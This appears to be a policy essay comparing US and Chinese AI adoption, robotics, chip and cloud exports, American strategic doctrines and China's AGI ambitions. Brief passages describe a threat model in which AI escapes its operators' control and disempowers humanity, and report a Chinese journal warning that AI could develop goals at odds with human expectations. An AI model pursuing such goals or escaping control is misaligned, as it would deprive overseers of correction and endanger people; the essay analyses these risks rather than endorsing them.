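Microsoft's estimate of AI adoption among working-age Americans has since risen to 31.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and to 33.0 per cent in the second, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). That puts the United States only 21st in the world. The United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1 per cent, so a country can be far ahead in using AI without building the best models.

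The Chinese figure is much less reliable. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft mainly observes activity on Windows desktops and tablets, then scales it up to account for phones. It counts anyone who visited one of 19 AI tools at least once in the period. These include the Chinese services DeepSeek, ERNIE Bot and Tongyi Qianwen but not Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance that Asia Society says has more than 100 million daily users. Microsoft also has limited coverage of parts of China.

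A Chinese count of generative AI users is nearly five times the headcount CSIS derived from Microsoft's estimate. The government-run China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) reported more than 700 million users by the end of June 2026, over half the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). Some of the difference is real growth, since Microsoft's figure is from 2025, and some arises because CNNIC also counts people outside working age.

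CNNIC's 50 per cent and Microsoft's 33 per cent do not show that China leads, because surveys tend to find more users than Microsoft does in the United States too. McKinsey's 57 per cent for North America is about twice Microsoft's American figure from the same year, though McKinsey asked people in business. China's true share is probably well above 15 per cent, but whether it is above America's is unknown, because nobody with good coverage of both countries has counted users in the same way in each.

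### Firms that use AI

Business use of AI matters more for national productivity than personal use. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), an article in *Fortune*, cites recent US Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI. The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms.

The nearest Chinese equivalent comes from the same CNNIC report. More than 30 per cent of China's larger manufacturers use AI, according to 郑 (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布*, a Chinese news summary. "Larger" officially means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, or roughly $3 million.

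These two numbers can't be compared directly, even though they look close. The Census Bureau surveys businesses in nearly every industry, and most American businesses have fewer than 20 employees. The Chinese figure leaves out banks, shops and software companies, as well as small firms, which usually adopt new technology later. It also covers AI technology in general, including systems that inspect products on an assembly line, which a manager might not think of as AI.

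None of these surveys measures how much of a firm's work AI does. A firm that uses AI to draft its newsletter counts the same as one that has reorganised its design process around AI. As with electric motors, the biggest gains will probably come from reorganising, so the most important adoption gap is the difference in how far US and Chinese firms have reorganised around AI, which nobody has measured.

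### Factories and robots

China's lead is clearest in industrial robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, Chinese factories installed 354,000 in 2025, or 59 per cent of the world total, while American factories installed almost 38,500, about a ninth as many. The gap in robots already at work is proportionally smaller because the United States started earlier. In 2024 China had about 2.03 million and the United States 394,000, by CSIS's figures.

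The United States, however, leads in robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The International Federation of Robotics puts it at 307 in the United States and 166 in China. The federation's figures for 2023 had China far ahead, with 470 robots against 295. China's density fell because the federation switched to updated figures from China's National Bureau of Statistics, which put the country's manufacturing workforce at roughly three times the number used before. The latest densities and the stock of robots in each country imply about 122 million manufacturing workers in China and 13 million in the United States.

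A low density can therefore mean that a country has many workers, rather than few robots. Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) reports that Sweden has more robots per worker than the United States. Sweden's factories still make far less. Density helps show how far automation has gone and how much room is left, but the stock of robots and the number of new ones matter more for total output.

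China may soon catch up on density as well. Jeff Burnstein, president of the American robotics trade association A3, told The Robot Report that China was likely to advance quickly at its current pace. To match America's present density with its own workforce unchanged, China would need about 1.7 million more robots than it had in 2024. At 354,000 new robots a year, that would take about five years, or longer once old robots need replacing.

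Robots in China also work in a wide range of industries. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics factories installed 27 per cent of the country's new robots in 2025, while carmakers installed 78,900 and metal and machinery firms nearly as many. In the United States, carmakers alone installed about 35 per cent of new robots. Chinese companies supplied 55 per cent of the robots installed in China, so a foreign embargo would slow the country's automation but not stop it.

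Factories might be good at turning AI into output for several reasons. A factory repeats tasks thousands of times a day and measures the results, so managers can quickly see whether an AI system helps, and small improvements add up. Better machine vision lets a robot pick up parts that are not in exactly the right place, a job that used to need a person. The International Federation of Robotics says AI also makes robots easier to program, which lowers the cost of installing them. Once a system works on one production line, the company can copy it to others. China's current Five-Year Plan directs AI research towards such physical uses.

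Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's economy and about a tenth of America's. If AI raised factory output by 20 per cent in both countries, national output would therefore rise by about 5 per cent in China and 2 per cent in the United States.

But today's AI is best at work done on computers, and services make up a larger share of the US economy than of China's. If AI improves software, finance and law long before it improves welding, the United States will gain more at first. Many industrial robots also use no AI and only repeat a programmed movement. Robot counts therefore indicate how ready a country is to use AI in its factories rather than how much it already does.

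### China's record with earlier technologies

Jeffrey Ding argues in *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023) that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them. China ranks much lower on indicators of how widely firms take up new technology than on indicators of invention, such as research spending and patents. Chinese consumers took up mobile payments very quickly, but Chinese businesses were slow to adopt cloud computing and industrial software.

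Ding supports the argument with two historical cases. Anyone who looked only at science would have underrated the United States in the late 19th century. After the Second World War, many people overrated the Soviet Union because it had excellent scientists, although new technology spread poorly through its economy. If Ding is right, people who judge China by its papers, patents and best models will overrate it too.

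China's weakness in cloud computing could hold back its use of AI, because most firms rent AI through the cloud and get each new model as soon as the provider installs it. CSIS says that China's low rate of cloud adoption makes upgrades harder to roll out. But firms can also run China's many open-weight models on their own machines, though they have to buy and maintain the computers. The Chinese AI company Z.AI earns more than 60 per cent of its revenue from installing systems on customers' premises, according to Asia Society.

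Ding's evidence mostly predates ChatGPT, so it casts doubt on claims that China has already won at diffusion but doesn't prove that China will lose. The robot figures show that Chinese firms can adopt a technology very fast when it suits their factories and the state backs it.

### Models, clouds and chips abroad

Downloads are the most common evidence of China's reach abroad. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed 700 million downloads, and other developers have made more than 180,000 modified versions of them, according to Asia Society. But download counts don't directly measure use. A programmer may try a model once and delete it, and automated systems may download the same file every time they run a test. One download can also serve millions of people if a large company builds a product on it. Downloads are also an uneven basis for comparing China with the United States, because the leading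 American companies don't offer their best models for download.

Traffic on model marketplaces is a closer measure of actual use. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, ranks models by how much text they process. According to Asia Society, four of its six most-used models in April 2026 were Chinese. 郑 writes that CNNIC reported in September that Chinese teams had made all of the top six models on a global usage ranking.

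These rankings leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or through a large cloud company. Developers who use a marketplace are often looking for the cheapest adequate model, so the rankings probably favour Chinese models. They also measure the amount of text processed rather than the money spent. If Chinese models handled 60 per cent of the text on a marketplace at a tenth of the American price, they would earn only 13 per cent of the spending. Some users are also American, so the rankings don't measure only foreign markets. Airbnb, for instance, uses Qwen for customer service.

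The United States is far ahead in cloud computing. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together have more than half the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to CSIS. That share includes their sales at home, and much of it is ordinary storage and web hosting. The companies' data centres can also run Chinese models.

American companies also design most of the AI chips sold outside China. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is in charge of export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to buyers in China. Chinese production has grown since. CNNIC reports a cluster of 100,000 AI chips built entirely with Chinese technology, but that cluster is in China, so it is not evidence of exports. Chip sales also do not show whose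 models the buyers run. Most Chinese models are still designed for chips from the American company Nvidia, though Asia Society notes that DeepSeek and others have begun to adapt theirs to Chinese chips.

One customer can therefore count for both countries. If a Brazilian bank runs Qwen on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre, the download counts as a success for China, and the chips and cloud service count as successes for the United States. Most of the money goes to American companies, because Alibaba gives away Qwen's weights. But the bank's programmers learn Alibaba's tools and may later buy its paid services. Some Chinese companies already earn money abroad. MiniMax gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from selling access to its models internationally.

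Washington could order Amazon to stop serving the bank, but nobody can take back a model that the bank has already downloaded. Cloud services and chips therefore give a government more direct power over foreign users than open models do. Open models exert influence more slowly, by shaping which tools people learn and which standards they follow. This is one reason the United States now tries to sell its chips, cloud services and models abroad as a package.

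### The measures compared

Someone who believes in diffusion has reason to follow every measure in the table, while someone who expects a decisive advantage would care about only a few, mainly those related to computing power or the ability to build weapons.

| Measure | Current leader | Main flaw | Which belief makes it important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people using AI | United States by Microsoft's estimate; unclear overall | Microsoft has thin data on China and does not track Doubao | Diffusion |
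| Number of people using AI | China | Reflects population, and a single visit can count | Diffusion |
| Share of firms using AI | Unclear | The two countries survey different kinds of firms | Diffusion |
| New industrial robots per year | China, by about nine to one | Many robots use no AI | Diffusion; also decisive advantage, if winning requires mass production of weapons |
| Robots per manufacturing worker | United States | Changes greatly with the estimate of China's workforce | Diffusion |
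| Downloads of open models | China | A download is not use, and the best American models are not available to download | Diffusion |
| Traffic on model marketplaces | China | Misses direct sales and counts text instead of money | Diffusion |
| Cloud market share | United States | Includes home sales and services unrelated to AI | Both, since data centres serve customers and can also run AI research |
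| AI chips sold abroad | United States | Does not show whose models run on the chips | Both, since sales bring income but also give other countries computing power |

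## How American strategists divide

Americans who shape AI policy disagree about which of these measures to watch. For most of them, the choice depends on whether they think AI will soon become so powerful that one country could use it to disarm all the others and, if so, whether its builders can keep it under control.

Someone who answers yes to both questions holds what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, and has the most reason to watch the frontier lead. Someone who answers yes to the first and no to the second holds what they call the extinction doctrine. On this view AI becomes just as powerful just as fast, but it escapes its operators' control and kills or permanently disempowers humanity, so it hardly matters whether an American or a Chinese company builds it first. Someone who answers no to the first question holds some version of the replacement doctrine, and has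 more reason to watch adoption, factories and foreign markets.

### Keeping the lead at the frontier

Several senior officials under President Biden wanted the United States to stay as far ahead of China as possible in chips and models. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, organised an exercise in the White House Situation Room to work out where an AI arms race with China might lead. According to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, the possibilities included trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI. The results of the exercise are classified. In a speech that September, Sullivan said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips, and that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The next month the administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

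It is harder to tell how much these controls had to do with AGI. Liu, who wrote the Transformer article on the AI race, cites *WIRED* reporting that traces them to a few people who had overlapped at a Georgetown University research centre and the White House science office, including Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became technology advisers in Biden's White House. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in those years, a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". But the controls came out a month before ChatGPT, and Liu writes that senior officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Fear of a decisive advantage was therefore probably one motive among several in 2022, and a stronger one later.

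In March 2025, after leaving office, Buchanan told the journalist Ezra Klein that extremely capable AI would have profound economic, military and intelligence effects, and that American security depended on keeping the lead. Sullivan has since become more of a hedger. In his 2026 essay with Tal Feldman, he would prioritize the frontier only if progress leads to superintelligence.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out a fuller plan for using a frontier lead in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He calls it an "entente strategy" and credits it to a RAND draft. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep its rivals from getting the chips to do the same. It would use the AI to gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of the economic benefits in return for supporting democracy. Amodei hopes democracies can turn a temporary lead into a "durable advantage",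 and at best into an "eternal 1991", in which they keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

The plan needs a large and lasting lead. If Chinese models stay seven or eight months behind and anyone can download them, a country that receives this offer could refuse it and use slightly older AI instead. Amadori and colleagues note that people who want a coalition to win this way seldom predict confidently that it will. These advocates regard China as a serious contender and see speed as a way to improve the coalition's odds.

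### Winning users and customers

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, defined victory by market share, saying the United States wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, the gap to watch is in foreign market share. Sacks also follows the frontier. In June 2026, after he had left the post, he warned that too much regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The two concerns are compatible, since better models help sell the rest of the stack.

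In a 2025 post, Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, gave a reason to care less about the frontier. He called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz, who quotes the post in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, objects that people who dismiss "imminent" AGI often mean only that it won't arrive in the very near future, then make policy as if it were decades away.

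Mowshowitz is right about this. A disappointing model in 2025 might count against AGI in 2026, but it is little evidence about 2030. Even Krishnan's narrower claim looks premature given the faster AI research that METR and the laboratories reported in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that Krishnan, who shaped the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, was due to leave the White House at the end of June 2026 to start an AI policy institution.

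Eric Schmidt and the technology analyst Selina Xu recommended a similar policy without claiming to know when AGI would arrive. In an August 2025 *New York Times* essay, they wrote that Silicon Valley's fixation on superhuman AI was distracting it from using the AI that already existed. They feared that the United States would fall behind China, which emphasized applications.

Alvin Graylin's 2026 paper for Asia Society goes further and disputes that reaching AGI first would be decisive at all. He argues that rivals would copy the technology and that armed forces can't use a new model straight away. The American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work. Graylin cites reports that American forces planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude, partly because certification had not kept up. A country that reached superintelligence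 first would have to either attack with an untested system or wait, and its advantage could disappear within weeks or months.

This is a good argument about how armed forces buy software in normal times. It is weaker in the case believers in a decisive advantage have in mind, because a government that thought it had a few months of overwhelming superiority could waive the tests.

Graylin also compares the two countries to hunters in a standard problem from game theory. Two hunters who work together can catch a stag, which feeds both for a month. Either can catch a hare alone, which lasts a week, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In Graylin's version, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China is collecting hares, such as AI for factories and hospitals. He would have both countries concentrate on hares for now and pursue the stag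 together once they know how to manage the risks. The comparison works only if neither country can catch the stag alone, but people who believe in a decisive advantage think one can.

### The same belief, different policies

People can expect superintelligence and still oppose racing for it. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility seriously but oppose a race because they fear both war and losing control of the AI. In late 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

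Alexandr Wang has moved towards this position. In January 2025, when he ran Scale AI, he took out a full-page newspaper ad telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". By late 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer, and wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Both statements fit a belief in very powerful AI, but his later doubt about control would make winning much less attractive.

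Amodei's emphasis has changed too. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) dates his call for the industry to slow down to 12 September 2026. He still cares about the lead over China, which is why he called Anthropic's six-week training delay very substantial. He wants to use part of the lead for safety, which gives him another reason to want a lead.

People can also support chip controls without expecting AGI. Graylin would keep them for military technology and weapons of mass destruction, and concedes that they might give the United States time in a war. The historian Chris Miller, quoted in Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argues that the controls have significantly slowed China down. That would be useful in any long economic or military rivalry, however AI develops.

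Schmidt has supported policies that suit different beliefs. In 2021 he chaired a national commission that recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In March 2025 he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed deterring any country from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. Five months later, he and Xu urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. He need not have changed his mind each time, because someone who doesn't know when superintelligence will arrive can want deterrence in case it comes soon and wider adoption in case it doesn't.

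| Who | What they expect | Gaps they have most reason to watch | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Extremely powerful AI soon | Frontier lead and compute | Keep advanced chips from China, and use some of the lead for safety |
| Sullivan | Superintelligence is possible but uncertain | Frontier lead and compute; adoption if progress slows | Tight chip controls, with more spending on adoption if AI levels off |
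| Sanders | Superintelligence is possible and dangerous | None, if nobody can control it | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| Sacks | A contest for market share | Foreign markets, then the frontier lead | Sell American technology widely and regulate lightly |
| Schmidt and Xu | AGI at an unknown date | Adoption | Put existing AI to use |
| Graylin | No decisive advantage from AGI | Adoption | Narrower chip controls and talks with China on safety |

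### Do interests drive the beliefs?

Some critics think companies promote the race with China because it is good for business. Liu makes this case in the Transformer article, drawing on *When the chips are down*, a paper Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Liu says technology companies have used China to argue for many different things. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website saying a Californian AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

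The most damaging example is from 2017, when, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked them for billions of dollars for OpenAI. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

Belief in a decisive advantage can also attract investors. In a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

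Other critics describe a wider group of beneficiaries. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research organisation critical of the technology industry, says technology companies and the defence establishment were the loudest voices for an "AI arms race" in 2019. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, and finds that industry witnesses connected unfettered AI development with American values and that several senators later did the same. The witnesses may have persuaded the senators, or the senators may already have agreed with them.

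The same charge applies to people who favour diffusion. Nvidia, which earns money by selling chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the turn towards exporting American AI partly to technology executives looking for profits abroad. Sacks is a technology investor, Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

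Transformer has financial ties of its own, which the article discloses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation funded RAND and the Georgetown centre, gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Liu's criticism of several organisations that share a funder with the article is some evidence of independence. But the foundation also works on catastrophic risks from AI, and people concerned about those risks often dislike AI races.

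The article includes no replies from the companies and officials it accuses, but some have answered similar charges elsewhere. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would benefit it. Amodei replied that the company gives up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled firms. That refusal also makes its models harder for Chinese rivals to copy. When the *New York Times* examined Sacks's investments the next month, his spokeswoman said the claim of a conflict of interest was false and that he had followed the ethics rules.

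Companies' commercial interests explain which policies they support better than they show whether their predictions are true. American AI laboratories gain if their Chinese competitors have fewer chips, while Nvidia gains if it can sell more, but neither fact is evidence of how fast AI will improve. Long before companies were selling chatbots, I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom argued that machines might surpass people very quickly. Amodei's call for a slowdown is also hard to explain by commercial interest, since Anthropic bears some of the cost. Rendall and colleagues make a more useful comparison with earlier cases in which groups that had privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. Those cases are a reason to give more weight to outside tests than to companies' claims about themselves or China.

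### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that SI takes over the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which could include a spam filter.

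The reasons for the name had little to do with forecasts of AGI. Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). He asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The six technology leaders who also signed the document he posted included Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who disagree about selling chips to China.

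The order is therefore not evidence that the government thinks superintelligence has arrived or is about to. Giella quotes the order's claim that AI systems increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". This shows enthusiasm, but someone who compared AI to electricity could be just as enthusiastic.

The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* website says that America is in a race for Super Intelligence, and that "whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain the economic and security rewards. The talk of a race sounds like the dominance doctrine, but a country could have the largest ecosystem, with the most developers, customers and data centres, without having the best model. The government's measure of success has not changed since the 2025 AI Action Plan, which said almost the same about the largest "AI ecosystem".

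The new vocabulary makes official statements harder to interpret. If Congress banned "superintelligence", as Sanders wants, it would have to specify that the ban did not cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models that are close to superintelligence in the older sense, and Governor Gavin Newsom has told Californian agencies to keep using "AI". The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition. If Congress adopted one that covered only very capable systems, the government's use of the term would be better evidence of what it expects.

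For now, the US government's policies are better evidence. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reviews American policy documents up to July 2026 and finds that they encourage the spread of AI among allies and restrict the supply of key technology to rivals. But in January 2026 the government relaxed its rules on selling some advanced chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently raced. The government would be unlikely to sell those chips if it were convinced that a few months' lead would decide everything, and it would have little reason to restrict the rest if it cared only about market share. This mix could be a deliberate hedge, a compromise between officials who disagree, or a result of bargaining over trade, and the documents don't show which.

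## Whether China is racing for AGI

Many American arguments about AI assume that China is trying to build AGI first. If it isn't, an American lead at the frontier is more secure than it looks, because China is spending less than it could on catching up. An American lead in adoption would be less secure, because China would be putting most of its effort into adoption. China's aims also affect how likely it is to sabotage an American AGI project.

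The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use, but several of the companies that build China's best models say they want AGI.

### The AI Plus targets

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for AI Plus, a programme to bring AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation. The English summary from China's State Council gives targets for three years:

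- By 2027, "new-generation intelligent terminals" and AI agents should reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent.
- By 2030, that rate should exceed 90 per cent.
- By 2035, China should have an "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

The full text, in a translation published by the newsletter Geopolitechs, lists intelligent terminals such as phones and computers with built-in AI, connected cars and robots. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes the 2030 target as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy. This overstates the target, because a company can buy laptops with built-in AI and hardly change how it works.

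As Transformer notes, the guidelines do not mention AGI or superintelligence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the programme a "diffusion plan" in the title of *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* But the guidelines also call for more efficient ways to train models and for "ultra-large" computing clusters. Such clusters could help a laboratory build AGI, but China would also need a lot of computing power to run ordinary AI for more than a billion people.

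### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, sets the government's priorities until 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. The government promises in it to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (translation from the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. However, Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) traces the idea back to China's 2017 AI plan and notes that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, discussed it in April 2023.

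The passage may not be about AGI at all. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), is the usual translation of AGI, but *tongyong* can also mean "general-purpose". Johanna Costigan points out in the DigiChina forum that American definitions usually compare AI with human intelligence, while the Chinese term describes how many uses the AI has. In that sense, a chatbot that can translate, write code and answer customers' questions is already fairly general, whether or not it can match skilled people.

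The surrounding text supports both readings. In the English version, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the next sentence calls for developing general-purpose language models together with industry-specific ones, where "general-purpose" clearly refers to the range of uses. But China already has general-purpose models, so a promise to explore paths towards them would be odd. The government probably means something more capable than today's AI, without committing to a definition or a date.

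China doesn't seem to be in a hurry to build AGI. Costigan notes that AGI appears in the five-year plan but not in the 2026 Government Work Report, which sets the agenda for a single year. The online post criticizes the plan for giving AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and concludes that its drafters probably don't understand what AGI means. But they may understand it and not expect it by 2030.

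### What officials seem to believe

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing for AGI. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers saw today's kind of AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to get there. They also found no sign of a huge state project like the Manhattan Project. When Chinese companies produced models close to the best Western ones, the government responded by promoting adoption more strongly. The Transformer article draws on Ó hÉigeartaigh's research, so this article does not independently support it.

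Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, they supposedly discussed that year's work report. The final version mentioned AI Plus, the wide use of large models, and phones and computers with built-in AI, but it did not call for a national push towards AGI, even if Liang had asked for one.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes the opposite view, based partly on President Xi Jinping's speeches. In 2018 Xi described AI as a way to seize the initiative in global technological competition, and called for China to lead in theoretical research and control key technologies. The article treats this as a blueprint that presupposed AGI, while conceding that Xi did not use the term. This is weak evidence, because a government could want all of those things from a technology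 it expected to work like electricity. China's top economic planning body has itself compared AI to electricity and the steam engine, in an article in the Party's main newspaper.

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Only two months earlier, VandeHei had written that Beijing was not very worried about rogue AI and mainly feared that people would use AI against the regime.

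So at least some people close to the leadership take the first step of the decisive-advantage argument seriously. But the *Qiushi* article stressed the danger of losing control, which is as much a reason for caution as for speed, though it did not call for slowing down. It may also represent only the journal's view.

### What the laboratories want

The companies are much less ambiguous. Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he was still committed to AGI. One source told the *South China Morning Post* that DeepSeek was interested only in work that would make its models more intelligent (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). The heads of Alibaba and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) have also said they want AGI.

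*China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that some Chinese developers are also pursuing AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Still, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they may want AGI very much without expecting it to give China power over everyone else.

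They also disagree about how to build AGI. Several prominent Chinese scientists think true AGI needs a body because it must be able to interact with the physical world. They include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing. Someone who agrees with them might see China's enormous number of factory robots as part of a race for AGI, because robots could supply the physical experience that language models lack.

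Until recently, Chinese laboratories' spending did not match their ambitions. Transformer reported that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. That comparison already looks dated, because Zhipu's market value had reached $95 billion by June 2026, and it could raise several times that $2 billion by issuing new shares equal to a tenth of its existing ones. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round that month, including about 20 billion from Liang, and another 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in October.

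DeepSeek's October round brought in more than Microsoft's $13 billion investment, though American companies together are spending hundreds of billions on data centres. The money also buys less in China. According to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of the deal, DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through because the price of advanced Nvidia chips kept rising and it wanted protection in case the AI boom collapsed.

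### State money and pooled computing power

The same deal is the clearest sign so far of state support for a company that says it wants AGI. State investors' contribution rose from roughly 1 billion yuan in the first round, 2 per cent of the total, to roughly 28 billion in October, about 27 per cent. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, the original report, describes some of these investors as among China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

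That does not make DeepSeek a government AGI project. The investor with the most obvious policy purpose was China's national AI fund, which put in 1 billion yuan each time, less than 1 per cent of the October round. Much more came from state-owned telephone companies, financial firms and an insurer. They may have followed a political signal, but they also had an ordinary reason to buy shares in one of China's most successful start-ups. DeepSeek's cheap open models are also useful for AI Plus, so a government that cared only about diffusion might still want to fund it.

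The Five-Year Plan calls for monitoring and scheduling computing power nationwide. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that the purpose is to send work to data centres with spare capacity. Many local governments built data centres without checking whether anyone needed them, and organisations that run their own computers often use them inefficiently. US chip controls have made this waste more costly. Without this context, the plan could also be misread as preparation for one enormous training run.

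A network like this suits thousands of separate jobs, such as running a hospital's diagnostic software or a factory's inspection system. It is much less suitable for training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and slow connections between distant sites leave many of them waiting. The plan's ultra-large clusters would be better for that, but so far the government has promised only to study whether to build them. China already has a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips, but how much it helps with training such a model depends on who gets to use it and for how long.

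### A choice or a necessity

Sheehan thinks the government favours diffusion by choice. He told Transformer that the Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now, and that AI Plus fits how officials thought about AI six years ago. They held this view before the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, so chip shortages can't be the original cause. Diffusion also suits China's needs. According to VandeHei, China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, and it has nearly as many people over 60 as the entire US population. Robots and medical software would help with that now, while AGI might arrive too late or not at all.

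But we can't tell from officials' views six years ago what they would do today with plenty of chips, because few governments were planning for AGI then. The same officials might reach a different conclusion now that American companies say they may be close to automating AI research.

Two other experts who say China is pursuing diffusion also mention shortages. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, says that diffusion suits China's industry, data and large supply of mid-level engineers. She adds that betting everything on reaching AGI through more computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI. The summary of Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to "both industry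 constraints and Beijing's policy focus".

Both explanations are probably right, but for different groups. The government seems to have chosen diffusion, while at least some of the laboratories would build larger models if they had the chips. Investors have given DeepSeek a lot of money, even though it is interested only in making AI more intelligent.

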